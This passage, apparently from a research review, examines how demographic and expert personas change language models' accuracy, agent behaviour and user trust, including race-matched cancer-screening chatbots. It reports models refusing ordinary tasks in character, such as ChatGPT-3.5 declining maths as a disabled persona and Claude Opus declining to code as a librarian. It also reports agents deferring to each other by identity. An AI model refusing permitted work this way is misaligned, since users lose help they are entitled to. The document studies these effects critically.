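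Other researchers have found personal detail more useful. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built similar models of 500 people from a long-running German survey and found that predictions improved as they added more of each person's answers. The best correlation was 0.590. They also cite a study in which predictions based on two-hour interviews scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for predictions based on demographics alone. A score of 1 would mean predicting people's answers as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. A user's statements about herself are therefore likely to be a better guide to her opinions than the group she belongs to.

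Opinions on different questions also form patterns, which testing one question at a time can't detect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a small model, Phi-3, with World Values Survey responses for ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives. Personas brought the model's answers to single questions closer to the survey responses for nine of the ten groups.

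Williams and colleagues then tested whether the personas reproduced the links between answers. For example, if the groups that value family most also respect authority most, the personas for those groups should show the same link. They calculated the links between all pairs of questions with ordered answers, once for people and once for the personas, and the two sets correlated at only 0.158. The links from two random halves of the real survey correlated at 0.999. A version of the model trained on Reddit posts by group members did better on single questions but worse on the links, at 0.090. So, at least in a model this small, a persona can sound right on individual subjects without having a coherent outlook like its group's.

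### From ratings to advice

Most requests for help don't call for a rating. A tenant who asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit needs to know the law, which doesn't depend on what Black women or White men think of it. The rating studies therefore don't show that a matching persona gives minority users worse legal or medical advice.

They matter more when a user asks how to interpret what someone else said, such as a colleague's joke. If the results on Reddit comments carry over, an assistant with a Black woman's persona would tend to overstate how offensive Black women would find the joke, and might push the user to make a complaint she otherwise wouldn't have made. The default assistant could err too, since most of the tuned models' offensiveness ratings were closer to those of White annotators. A single verdict from either would also hide disagreement within the group, like that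 among the four women who rated the Reddit comment. Without using a persona, the assistant could instead explain that people differ and ask the user what she thought of the joke.

Even a perfect forecast of a group's opinion would not settle what a member of that group should do. Pitkin's distinction between what people want and what is good for them applies here too. A user may learn that nearly everyone in her community would find the joke offensive and still have to decide whether to report it. That decision depends on her evidence, her employer's procedures and what she can risk losing.

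A group's judgments matter more when a company makes rules for many people, such as which comments to remove. The company might try to save money by using a model with a Black profile instead of Black reviewers, but Occhipinti and colleagues warn against using demographic prompts in place of recruiting people from the groups concerned.

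## What a persona does to reasoning and accuracy

A demographic persona shouldn't change how often a model answers factual questions correctly, except on questions about the persona's own group, where it may bias the answers. People can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive, but a chemistry question has the same answer for everybody. Yet in 2023 personas sometimes changed accuracy drastically. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT-3.5 lost more than a third of its correct answers when instructed to be a physically disabled person.

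### Nineteen personas and 24 tests

Gupta and colleagues chose 19 personas from five categories: disability, religion, race, gender and politics. They asked the model nearly 4,000 questions from 24 datasets under each persona. Most came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from high school history to professional law, and the rest covered sport and short Python programs. They used three different instructions to assign each persona and ran each instruction three times, so every score averages nine runs. For comparison, they also told the model to be "a human", which did not significantly change its accuracy, and "an average human", which lowered it.

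The physically disabled and religious personas scored on average more than 35 per cent below the "a human" persona. These are relative drops, so a fall from 60 to 39 per cent correct would count as 35 per cent. The physically disabled, religious and atheist personas each did significantly worse on at least 20 of the 24 datasets. The African persona did significantly worse on only 4, and the woman, man and Caucasian personas showed no significant loss overall.

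Some of the pattern fits familiar stereotypes. The religious persona lost 69 per cent on college chemistry but only 11 per cent on world history, which is consistent with the stereotype that faith is incompatible with science. But no obvious stereotype explains why the disabled persona did worst on world history, where it lost 64 per cent. There is also no well-known stereotype that atheists do badly on exams.

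The researchers also tried 12 of the personas on three other models, with one instruction and one run each. In Llama-2 70B, 10 of the 12 did significantly worse than "a human". Gender mattered more there than in ChatGPT-3.5, with two of the gender personas differing significantly on 13 datasets. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with significant differences for 5 of the 12: the disabled, religious, atheist, Obama supporter and Trump supporter personas. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 showed bias for all 12 and was worse than the June version used in the main tests.

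Most users belong to several of these groups, so Gupta and colleagues also combined personas. The model's score as a "physically disabled man" fell between its scores as a physically disabled person and as a man. It scored higher as a physically disabled religious person than as either a physically disabled person or a religious person. The researchers suggest that when only one of the two identities triggers a bias on a given question, the other weakens it. Adding up the losses for each of a user's identities would therefore overstate the harm, at least in this model.

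### Refusals and silent mistakes

Some of the errors were refusals that cited the persona's identity. One reply to a maths question began, "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform complex mathematical calculations". The same model answered no when asked directly whether disabled people are worse at maths. Refusals like this made up 58 per cent of the disabled persona's errors, 49 per cent of the religious persona's and 35 per cent of the atheist's. For the personas based on race, gender or politics, they made up less than 11 per cent.

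The remaining errors were ordinary wrong answers that didn't mention the persona. To see whether personas made these more common, the researchers compared pairs of personas only on questions that both had answered. The gaps shrank but didn't disappear. In college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39 per cent lower than the Obama supporter persona.

A mistake the user doesn't notice is worse for her than a refusal. If an assistant refuses to answer a question about a drug interaction because it is "a religious person", she will be annoyed and look elsewhere. In the earlier formula for the value of advice, a refusal causes her no loss, but acting on a wrong answer does.

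Gupta and colleagues tried to remove the bias by adding a sentence to the persona instruction. The table shows how much lower the disabled persona scored than an able-bodied one, in relative terms, where 0 means no gap.

| Added to the instruction | World history | Law | College maths | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.6% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 26.1% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 65.2% | 49.6% | 33.7% | 41.7% |
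| Don't make stereotypical assumptions | 64.1% | 35.4% | 5.9% | 32.9% |
| Treat the role as being as competent as any human | 56.3% | 29.5% | 16.8% | −4.2% |
| A suitable profession, such as "a physically-disabled lawyer" | 2.5% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 12.0% |

The maths and physics tests have only about 100 questions each, so the figures in those two columns are noisy. On the history and law tests, which have more than 200 questions each, none of the three general warnings came close to closing the gap.

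There are two likely reasons. First, forbidding refusals deals only with the visible errors, and a model that would have refused may guess instead. Second, the instruction still made it "critical" to stay true to the role's characteristics, and a general warning about stereotypes doesn't identify which supposed characteristics are false. Naming a profession rules some of them out, because a lawyer, for example, must know some law. But a general-purpose assistant can't know in advance which profession the next question will call for, and telling the persona to be "an expert in the subject" left a gap of 76 per cent on world history.

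### Was the model only following orders?

One of the three instructions was that the model's responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Most people can't answer college physics questions, so a model that followed this instruction should get many of them wrong. The researchers' wording might therefore have caused the drop in accuracy, and few companies would put that wording in a product.

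Obedience to the instruction would explain a general loss of accuracy better than an uneven one. If the model had been imitating ordinary people's knowledge, the man and woman personas should have dropped to about the level of "an average human". They stayed level with "a human", while the disabled persona fell below "an average human". The gaps were also still large when the warnings in the table above were added to a different instruction ("Take the role of..."), which doesn't mention knowledge or abilities.

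Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, later used the "knowledge and abilities" sentence with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They tested five gender and four race personas on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Within each category, the best and worst personas differed by only 2.2 to 5.7 percentage points, so the sentence doesn't produce large gaps between personas in every model. But Li and colleagues didn't test disability or religion, where ChatGPT-3.5 had done worst. DeepSeek-V3's scores with gender personas also differed from its score with no persona by an average of 18 points, which is unexplained.

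The size of the loss still depends on the wording of the instruction. With one of the three instructions, the disabled persona's average loss of accuracy in ChatGPT-3.5 rose from 40 to 53 per cent. All three also require the model to stay in character. A company that uses only "You are a Hispanic woman", which has no such requirement, should probably expect smaller losses than Gupta and colleagues found.

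### Agents and a card game

A persona might do more damage when a model works as an agent than when it answers an exam question in one reply. An agent works through a task in several steps, for example by running a command on a computer, reading the result and deciding what to do next, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave 23 personas to agents built on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The agents did household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, played a card game, ran operating-system commands and queried databases. Scores changed most in the card game. The table shows the scores for the race and origin personas.

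| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

DeepSeek's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when it answered as someone "from Africa", the largest drop in the study. Cao and colleagues interpret such changes as signs of human-like stereotypes, but the results don't fit that interpretation well. DeepSeek scored 20 points higher as a Black person than as someone from Africa. And if the stereotypes came from widely shared text, the groups should rank in roughly the same order in all three models, but Qwen3 did worst as a White person and GPT-4o-mini did worst as someone from America.

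The comparison with no persona has a separate problem, because the baseline left out more than the persona. The researchers assigned each persona through a short scripted exchange in which the user states the role and the model agrees to help, and the baseline had no such exchange. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 scored below their baselines with all six personas in the table, so the exchange itself may have made them play worse.

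Chance could also account for much of the variation. Cao and colleagues report no sample sizes, repeat runs or margins of error, but the household scores are all even numbers, which suggests 50 tasks. At that sample size, a success rate of 52 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, and the race and origin personas never changed a household score by more than 6 points.

By the same reasoning, the operating-system scores are consistent with a test of 144 tasks, and the database scores with one of 300. Scores on these technical tests were more stable than the others, rarely changing by more than 5 points. Cao and colleagues conclude that personas affect planning and strategy more than technical work, but larger tests also give steadier scores, so test size may explain some of the difference.

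The number of card games can't be worked out this way. If the score is a simple win rate, chance could easily produce a drop from 71.2 to 45.0 over 20 games. Over 100 games, chance would be very unlikely to produce a drop that large, even in the most extreme of the 69 combinations of persona and model.

A single comparison between agents can be unreliable. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the same 60 bioinformatics problems three times, with and without a long description of an expert bioinformatician. The expert persona's solve rate was 11.7 points below the default assistant's in the first run, 18.3 points below in the second, and equal to it in the third. DeepSeek's loss in the card game may be real, but without repeat runs it isn't good evidence that the model treats African identity as a handicap.

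### When the prompt format matters more than the persona

Accuracy also depends on choices unrelated to identity, such as whether the prompt asks for an explanation. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) measured the effect of these choices in *Persona Non Grata* by giving five small open models 41 personas and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under each of 48 settings. Each setting combined one of four persona instructions, one of four ways to ask the question and one of three levels of temperature, which controls randomness.

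Their measure of accuracy instability is the difference to expect between two settings picked at random. For a persona *p*, it is

*I*<sub>A</sub>(*p*) = the average of |accuracy in setting *i* − accuracy in setting *j*| over all pairs of settings.

If a persona scores 60, 62 and 67 per cent in three settings, the gaps between its scores are 2, 5 and 7 points. Its instability is the average of those gaps, about 4.7 points. The model's overall instability is the average for all 41 personas.

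This measure can be high even if comparisons between groups are perfectly reliable. If asking for an explanation lowered every persona's score by five points, their order would stay the same. Guerra-Solano and Li therefore also rank the personas in each setting and calculate the standard deviation of each persona's rank. They give more weight to settings where the personas' scores are far apart, because a change of rank means little when the scores are nearly equal. They then multiply the average result by the typical spread between personas.

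Suppose a persona ranks 2nd in a setting where scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and 20th in a setting where it is 1 point. Weighted by those standard deviations, its average rank is (3 × 2 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 6.5, and the standard deviation of its rank is about 7.8. Multiplying 7.8 by the average standard deviation of the scores, 2 points, gives a ranking instability of 15.6.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability (points) | Ranking instability |
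|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Average accuracy can also stay similar while many individual answers change. With a given persona, Qwen2.5-14B answered some questions correctly in at least one of the 48 settings, but it answered fewer than half of those correctly in all 48.

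How the question was asked caused more instability than the temperature or the persona instruction. The most stable persona instruction was just the persona's name ("a woman"), and the two least stable were ones Guerra-Solano and Li took from Gupta and colleagues. In every model, the best and worst personas changed when the researchers switched from a stable combination of settings to an unstable one.

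A small gap between personas in a single setting is weak evidence of bias. If Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 44 per cent with a man persona and 42 per cent with a woman persona, another reasonable prompt would typically move either score by more than six points, and might put the woman persona ahead. To show that a model is biased against the woman persona, a researcher would need to find the gap in many settings.

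The disabled persona's accuracy loss in ChatGPT-3.5 passes this test easily, because it is far larger than any instability in the table and Gupta and colleagues averaged it over three instructions. Differences of a few points between race or gender personas don't pass it as easily. However, the largest model in the table has 14 billion parameters, and larger models were mostly more stable, so a small gap in a leading model might mean more.

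### Agents that defer to each other

Personas can also affect accuracy by changing how agents treat one another. Some products have several agents discuss a problem before they answer. Li and colleagues studied this by pairing agents that began with different answers. They kept those first answers fixed and changed only the agents' identities.

In debates over policy and ethics, a GPT-4o agent with no persona came round to a White persona's position 66 per cent of the time, and to a Black, Hispanic or Asian persona's position 76 to 79 per cent of the time. The researchers had removed claims about race and gender, so the debate topics can't explain this gap. Male personas were also less persuasive than female ones in most of the tests. Prejudice against minorities would produce roughly the opposite pattern.

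In the debates, agents usually changed their position more often when the other agent had the same identity. Gemini 1.5 Pro agents changed theirs 46 per cent of the time when both agents had the same race, compared with 34 per cent across all pairs.

When a question has a right answer, this deference can lead the group to a wrong one. In one of the paper's examples, a woman and a man discuss a science problem and settle on the woman's first answer whether it is right or wrong. With GPT-4o, groups that reached agreement were about 10 per cent more accurate when the Black agents started with the right answer and the White agents with the wrong one than when the roles were reversed.

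A company might have one agent check another's medical advice before a patient sees it. If the company gives both agents the patient's identity, the checker may be more likely to agree, which would make the check less useful.

### Expert personas

Developers often tell a model to be an expert, hoping for better answers. If even a flattering persona like this lowers accuracy, a demographic persona could lower it for reasons other than prejudice.

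In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), Hu, Rostami and Thomason found that expert personas lowered a model's accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6 per cent with no persona to 68.0 per cent with a very short one and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, the model was asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3. With no persona, it correctly answered 35/36. As a maths expert, it counted nine outcomes that total less than 3, when there is only one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

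The same personas improved other things, such as the tone and format of an email. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 53 to 71 per cent. Unlike the other models, those trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning scored better on reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, whether or not its expertise matched the question, so the extra text probably mattered more than the identity.

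*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from open-ended answers to 1,140 questions. The 38 expert roles made only small differences overall. Their answers sounded more expert but were harder to read. Relative to the default assistant's answers, they did best in medicine and psychology, where people often want advice.

Comparing a Black persona with the default assistant mixes the effect of being Black with the effect of having any persona. Adding a White persona would help separate them. Gupta and colleagues used "a human" as a control persona, which did not reduce ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy, so they can attribute the disabled persona's lower accuracy to the disability. For a user, though, the comparison with the default assistant is the one that matters, because she gets a worse answer whether the cause is a stereotype or a distraction.

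### The leading models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a leading 2026 model a persona with a race, religion or disability and measures its accuracy on ordinary questions, so it is unknown whether the demographic penalty persists in these models. The best evidence that it was shrinking is still the 2023 comparison, in which GPT-4-Turbo lost much less accuracy than ChatGPT-3.5, particularly with the disabled persona.

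Similar recent tests vary something other than the demographic identity assigned to the model. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), for example, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues described the user's identity to the model instead of assigning one to it. Other tests use occupations rather than demographic identities.

Kassis tested Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 on 4,488 science questions, using 100 professional profiles. A full profile of several thousand words, matched to the subject, changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.5 to +0.2. The closest thing in the study to a demographic persona such as "You are a Hispanic woman" is the profile's opening sentence, which only states the role. The effect of that sentence alone works out at about −0.1 points.

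Kassis also gave the model profiles from unrelated fields. If it had been imitating what such a specialist would know, its accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it was only about 0.3 points below the default assistant's. On the bioinformatics problems, the profile did worse mainly because the agent had to reread the long text at every step, so it ran out of time or tokens more often. In the first run, agents that finished within the limits solved about 88 per cent of the problems with or without the profile.

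Models still sometimes refuse tasks in character. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, their makers' flagship models at the time. One persona was Linnea, a research librarian whose biography did not say whether she could program.

When given the persona of Linnea, a librarian, Opus passed 67 per cent of the test cases on average, compared with 92 per cent with no persona. In 55 of 60 replies it said it was a librarian or otherwise said it wasn't a programmer, and in 12 it wrote no code. GPT-5.5 fell only from 97 to 95 per cent and never refused. Salomon and colleagues noticed the refusals only after the experiment. With just 12 tasks, the difference between the two models' accuracy is not statistically reliable.

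Opus inferred what Linnea couldn't do and acted on that inference, much as ChatGPT-3.5 did with its disabled persona. Opus's inference was reasonable, if unhelpful, because most librarians aren't programmers, but a disability or a religion doesn't justify that kind of inference. A 2026 model may have learned not to make it from race or religion while still making it from jobs, but this would need testing.

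The test would need to be large, because small losses of accuracy matter when mistakes are dangerous. In the earlier hypothetical example about medicines, the persona leaves users worse off than the default assistant would if it lowers accuracy by more than about 1.1 points. Even with 4,488 questions, Kassis could not rule out a loss of that size.

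## Whether users trust an assistant that looks like them

The main practical argument for matching an assistant's persona to the user is that more people will act on its advice. Black viewers trusted the prostate cancer videos more when the presenter was Black, and designers of health software have tried to reproduce this effect with avatars and names. *Virtual Health Assistants in Preventive Cancer Care Communication* (Raisa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of programs that imitate human conversation to encourage cancer screening. Matching the assistant's race or gender to the user's was one of the designers' main strategies.

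The health assistants described below all used scripts, not language models, so changing the persona couldn't make their information less accurate. That suits an experiment on trust but leaves out a risk with real chatbots. Most of the experiments measured trust, other impressions, or what people said they intended to do, and very few recorded what people actually did.

### From Sesi to Ebony

At one academic health system in Washington State, 61.5 per cent of eligible Black women were up to date with breast cancer screening, compared with 73.3 per cent of White women. Marcotte, Langevin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming*, set out to build a chatbot that could message women due for a mammogram, answer their questions and book the appointment. They interviewed 21 Black women, then showed an early version to three focus groups with nine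 participants in all.

That version had a Black character called Sesi, which means "sister" in Sotho, a language spoken mostly in southern Africa. The focus groups disliked it. One participant, who had never been to Africa, complained that other communities assume Black Americans know what it is like. Another said the chatbot "just didn't speak to me as being a Black woman" and asked who had made it.

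The women did value some kinds of resemblance. A picture of a Black mammography technician reassured them, and one woman wanted the people involved to be old enough to need a mammogram themselves. They also cared about things that had nothing to do with identity. They wanted to know more about self-examination and how to prepare, and said they would use the chatbot if it booked an appointment faster than a phone call.

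The team replaced Sesi with a character called Ebony. Bridgette Hempstead, who founded a support organisation for Black women with cancer, chose the picture, and a woman from an earlier focus group suggested the name. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026) then tested the new character on 494 Black women aged 40 to 74. Each woman watched an animated recording of the opening messages but could not reply. Ebony was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and wrote either directly or politely. A control version gave the same facts about breast cancer among Black women without a name, a picture or the word "I".

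| Version | Women | Trust (1 to 5) | Intention to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, polite | 94 | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Doctor, direct | 96 | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Survivor, polite | 104 | 3.68 | 3.58 |
| Survivor, direct | 89 | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| No persona | 111 | 3.54 | 3.50 |

Together, the two doctor versions scored 0.17 points above the control on trust (*p* = 0.04). If the doctor persona made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 4 per cent of the time. The survivor persona scored 0.14 points above the control, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). But the doctor and the survivor differed by only 0.03 points, so the result doesn't show that only the doctor persona works.

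Even the doctor's gain is uncertain. The five versions did not differ significantly in trust in an overall test (*p* = 0.29), and a standard correction for testing two personas would require a *p* below 0.025. Only the polite doctor scored significantly higher than the control on intention. Politeness is a doubtful explanation, because the women did not rate the polite versions as noticeably more polite than the direct ones.

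The gain in trust would also have little effect on whether women intend to use the chatbot. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional point of trust was associated with a 16-percentage-point rise in the chance that a woman was "very likely" to use it. If trust caused that rise, a gain of 0.17 points would increase the chance by about 3 percentage points.

The experiment also does not isolate race. The control lacked a face, a name and a friendly tone as well as a race. One woman who saw it called it "so cold" and suggested that it begin with "Hi". A warm White doctor called Melissa might have scored as well as Ebony. To show whether Ebony's race mattered, the experiment needed to include such a doctor giving the same messages.

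### Liked and resented

The women's written comments differed in ways the averages don't show. Many were pleased to see a Black woman, and one wrote, "Finally someone with melanin features." Others felt stereotyped. One objected that not all women of colour have natural hair and big hooped earrings. Another thought the doctor would have been just as effective as "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan".

Of the 383 women who saw a persona, 16 (about 4 per cent) described the name Ebony as stereotypical, inappropriate, patronising or offensive. Eleven of them had seen the doctor and five the survivor. Others may have felt the same without writing it down, since the question only asked what they liked or disliked about the presentation. A hospital that looked only at average trust would choose Ebony over the control without learning that the name had offended some patients.

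The persona's picture and name came from Black women, one of whom leads a cancer organisation. Other Black women still felt caricatured, so writing a persona with community members doesn't guarantee that the community will accept it.

The survivor persona caused a different problem, because it said that a mammogram had saved its life. Langevin and colleagues report that several women found the invented illness unrealistic, and one said it made the chatbot seem "a little untrustworthy". One woman objected, "She is just a chatbot," and suggested that a real survivor introduce herself and explain that she was using a chatbot to pass on her message. This would keep the shared experience without the false claim, but the researchers didn't test it.

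### ALEX

A separate team developed ALEX, a computer-generated clinician in a digital examination room who encourages people to get screened for colorectal cancer. ALEX comes in Black and White, male and female versions. *A Pilot Study Examining the Efficacy of Delivering Colorectal Cancer Screening Messages* (Krieger, Neil and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 1,363 adults who were overdue for screening to an animated ALEX, a still image of ALEX or a control condition. The study measured what people intended to do, and those who met the animated ALEX were the most likely to say they would talk to their doctor about screening.

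Matching ALEX's race to the participant's made a significant difference to screening intentions only when ALEX was a still image (*p* = 0.04). This could easily be chance, since it is a single result just under the significance threshold and appeared in only one of the two conditions. If the effect is real, race may matter less in the animated version because viewers can also judge ALEX by its voice and gestures. Raisa and colleagues report that 79 per cent of the participants were White, so most of the matches paired a White person with a White ALEX.

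The pattern was reversed in Oakland, where a Black doctor's photograph had no detectable effect but meeting him did. The two findings are compatible if the effect in Oakland came from what the Black doctors said or how they responded. ALEX followed the same script whatever its apparent race, so animating it couldn't add that kind of difference.

*Telehealth and racial disparities in colorectal cancer screening* (Cooks, Duke and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller analysis of matching from the same project. The study randomly assigned 2,267 people (840 Black and 1,427 White) to versions of ALEX that varied in race, gender and interactivity. The interactive ALEX spoke and asked multiple-choice questions, while the static one presented the same content as text and photographs. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they would talk to their clinician about screening with FIT, an at-home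 stool test.

The "match effect" in this study is easy to misread. The analysis estimates how much a matching ALEX changes the log-odds of stronger agreement, where 0 means no change:

- For Black participants, the estimate is +0.12, which multiplies the odds by about 1.13. The margin of error runs from 0.81 to 1.57.
- For White participants, it is −0.17, which multiplies the odds by about 0.84.
- The reported match effect is the difference between these, 0.12 − (−0.17) = 0.29, with *p* = 0.10.

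More than half of the 0.29 therefore comes from White participants, who tended to favor the Black ALEX. The estimate for Black participants alone is small and compatible with no benefit or a modest harm.

Participants of both races also rated the Black ALEX as more attractive. Cooks and colleagues suggest that its voice or apparent age may explain why White participants did. If the Black figures were simply more appealing, that might also be why Black participants preferred them.

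Matching had clearer effects on impressions. It raised ratings of ALEX's credibility more among Black participants than among White ones (a difference of 0.56, *p* = 0.01), and did the same for agreement with the statement "The information received was customized to me" (0.47, *p* = 0.01). Yet matching changed only the presenter and gave Black participants no additional information about their own risk.

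Cooks and colleagues propose that a matching clinician would influence intentions through these impressions. The match effect fell from 0.29 to 0.17 when they accounted for credibility, and to 0.07 when they accounted for attractiveness. This is weak support because participants rated ALEX and stated their intentions in the same questionnaire, so people who already meant to get screened may have liked ALEX more. The match effect on intentions was also not significant before these adjustments.

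### Letting people choose

Users can also pick the assistant themselves. In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) let 317 Black adults who were overdue for colorectal screening choose from four assistants, shown as pictures.

| Assistant chosen | Women (159) | Men (158) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 84% | 32% | 58% |
| Black man | 8% | 53% | 30% |
| White woman | 6% | 9% | 8% |
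| White man | 3% | 6% | 4% |

About 88 per cent chose a Black assistant. Men cared more about race than gender, since 85 per cent chose an assistant of their own race and 59 per cent chose one of their own gender. This is the clearest sign in the health studies that Black users want a matching assistant when offered one.

It is less clear how much they want an assistant that looks like them. Participants had to pick one of the four, and they gave up nothing by picking a Black assistant, since nobody asked them to choose between it and one that knew more about cancer. When they could choose between a talking assistant and plain text, about half chose the text. Sixty-four per cent wanted a human doctor of the same race and gender as their chosen assistant to introduce the program, so some of them may have wanted a matching doctor more than a matching assistant.

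Maxim and colleagues did not test whether choosing an assistant made people trust it more or get screened more often. They say researchers still need to test this in controlled experiments.

Designers can involve users before the character exists. Wilson-Howard, Vilaro and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Credible Virtual Clinician Promoting Colorectal Cancer Screening*, worked with Black men to shape a Black male version of ALEX. Raisa and colleagues report that 25 men took part in focus groups, came to regard the character as a "brother-doctor", and in many cases preferred it to physicians. Their enthusiasm went beyond the character's appearance to its role, which combined kinship with expertise. But men who helped improve the character are likely to think better of it than a stranger who first sees it on a phone.

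### The race of an assistant without a face

Many people may not experience Ebony's control version as racially neutral, even though it had no face or name. In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) examined whether people attribute a race to AI that has no human features, using five main studies and eight supplementary ones. Dolan (2026) describes this work in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*.

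In the first study, 459 American adults, divided equally among White, Black, Asian and Hispanic participants, said which racial group they associated with six technologies, including AI, a chatbot and a self-driving car. On average, they chose "White" for 72 per cent of the technologies. In the second study, 465 other adults typed their answers into a blank text box. They named a race for 75 per cent of the technologies, and 71 per cent of those answers were White, or about 53 per cent of all answers. The pattern held regardless of the participant's race.

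Both questions were about race, so the answers don't show that people think of it unprompted while using a chatbot. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz partly addressed this by adding a "no race" button in a supplementary study, and the people who chose a race were still more likely to choose White. Scientific American reported in 2026 that researchers who study robots also disagree about whether people perceive machines as having a race at all.

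Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest two reasons for the association. Western cultures often treat White as the default identity and stereotypically link it with intelligence and technical skill. People may also guess a system's race from the race of the people they believe build it, use it and supply its training data. Kanta Dihal, who has studied how films, toys and voice assistants portray AI, gave an explanation similar to the first in The Next Web's *Depictions of AI are overwhelmingly white and that's a serious problem* (2020). She argued that a society that has linked intelligence with White Europeans for centuries will picture an intelligent machine as White.

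Some women in the control group of the Ebony experiment may therefore have taken their chatbot to be White, with no other chatbot to compare it with, while women in the other group saw one that was clearly Black. Giving an assistant a Black persona can replace one perceived race with another, which could raise or lower trust.

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz also found, as Dolan reports, that people who saw AI as White tended to trust its recommendations more. People gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems with White or unspecified training data. A company that gives its tax assistant a Black persona might therefore win the trust of some Black clients but lead others to doubt the assistant's ability. That doubt would come from users' prejudice, but the company would still have to decide how to respond to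 it.

Minority users do not always favour an AI that resembles them. In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025), people played a cooperation game with an AI agent. Players who were not White viewed an agent described as White more positively than one described as Black. "Not White" covers many groups, so most of these players may not have shared the Black agent's race. But the result fits better with a stereotype about which machines are competent than with a general preference for one's own group.

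The White participants in the ALEX study, however, preferred the Black clinician. People may expect different things from a caring figure in a white coat than from an agent in a strategy game, so it would be unsafe to predict their reaction to a persona in one job from their reaction to it in another.

### Closeness and disappointment

A matching assistant might help more in counselling than in reminding people about a test, because counselling depends more on the relationship. In 2020, Liao and He tested "racial mirroring", giving a counselling chatbot the same race as its user. The Next Web reported that mirroring increased "perceived interpersonal closeness". The experiment predates ChatGPT and, like most of the others, measured how users felt. Closeness might lead a client to disclose more, but it might also keep her talking to a chatbot when she needs a therapist.

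An assistant's resemblance to the user can also make bad news seem less fair. *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by German and Swedish researchers in which 220 volunteers from Britain, Germany and the United States met an AI interviewer with an avatar. Most trusted the avatar, but their trust fell if they did not get the job. The volunteers most similar to their avatar in skin colour or gender were more likely to feel unfairly treated, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. *The face on an AI interviewer may matter* (Vargas, 2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the rejections were identical, so the applicants were reacting to the face.

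Perhaps people expect someone like them to be on their side, so a rejection feels like a betrayal. If so, a persona that gains users' trust could also make bad news harder to accept. A benefits chatbot often has to tell people that they don't qualify, and a legal assistant may have to tell a tenant that her landlord is right. If the tenant rejects that answer because it seems disloyal, she is worse off than if she had never expected loyalty. However, the experiment measured perceived fairness after a job interview, and nobody knows whether people react to unwelcome advice in the same way.

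### What a rating can and cannot measure

Perceived cultural competence is a user's judgement of how well a helper understands and respects her culture. Developers may be tempted to measure it because it takes only one question after a conversation. A similar measure is participants' agreement that ALEX's information was "customized to me". Matching ALEX's appearance to the participant's increased that agreement among Black participants relative to White participants without adding any information, so a high rating can come entirely from the presenter.

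An assistant's voice has a similar effect. In another part of *Voice and Choice*, Maxim and colleagues had Black adults listen to a White male assistant with one of several voices. When a synthetic voice was made faster and deeper to sound more confident, listeners rated the same information as more accurate (4.19 out of 5 instead of 4.05), but they were no more willing to get screened. Since a change of voice can raise these ratings, they are poor evidence that an assistant's information is correct.

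Ratings can also fail to show a real benefit, as the satisfaction scores in Oakland did. To know whether a persona helps users, a developer therefore has to find out what those users do.

Intentions are closer to behaviour, but people don't always act on them. Maxim and colleagues cite research in which about 70 per cent of people who strongly intended to get screened for colorectal cancer went on to do so. Nobody has shown that this share is the same for every persona. If a likeable persona makes people more eager to please it in a survey, it could increase stated intentions more than completed screenings.

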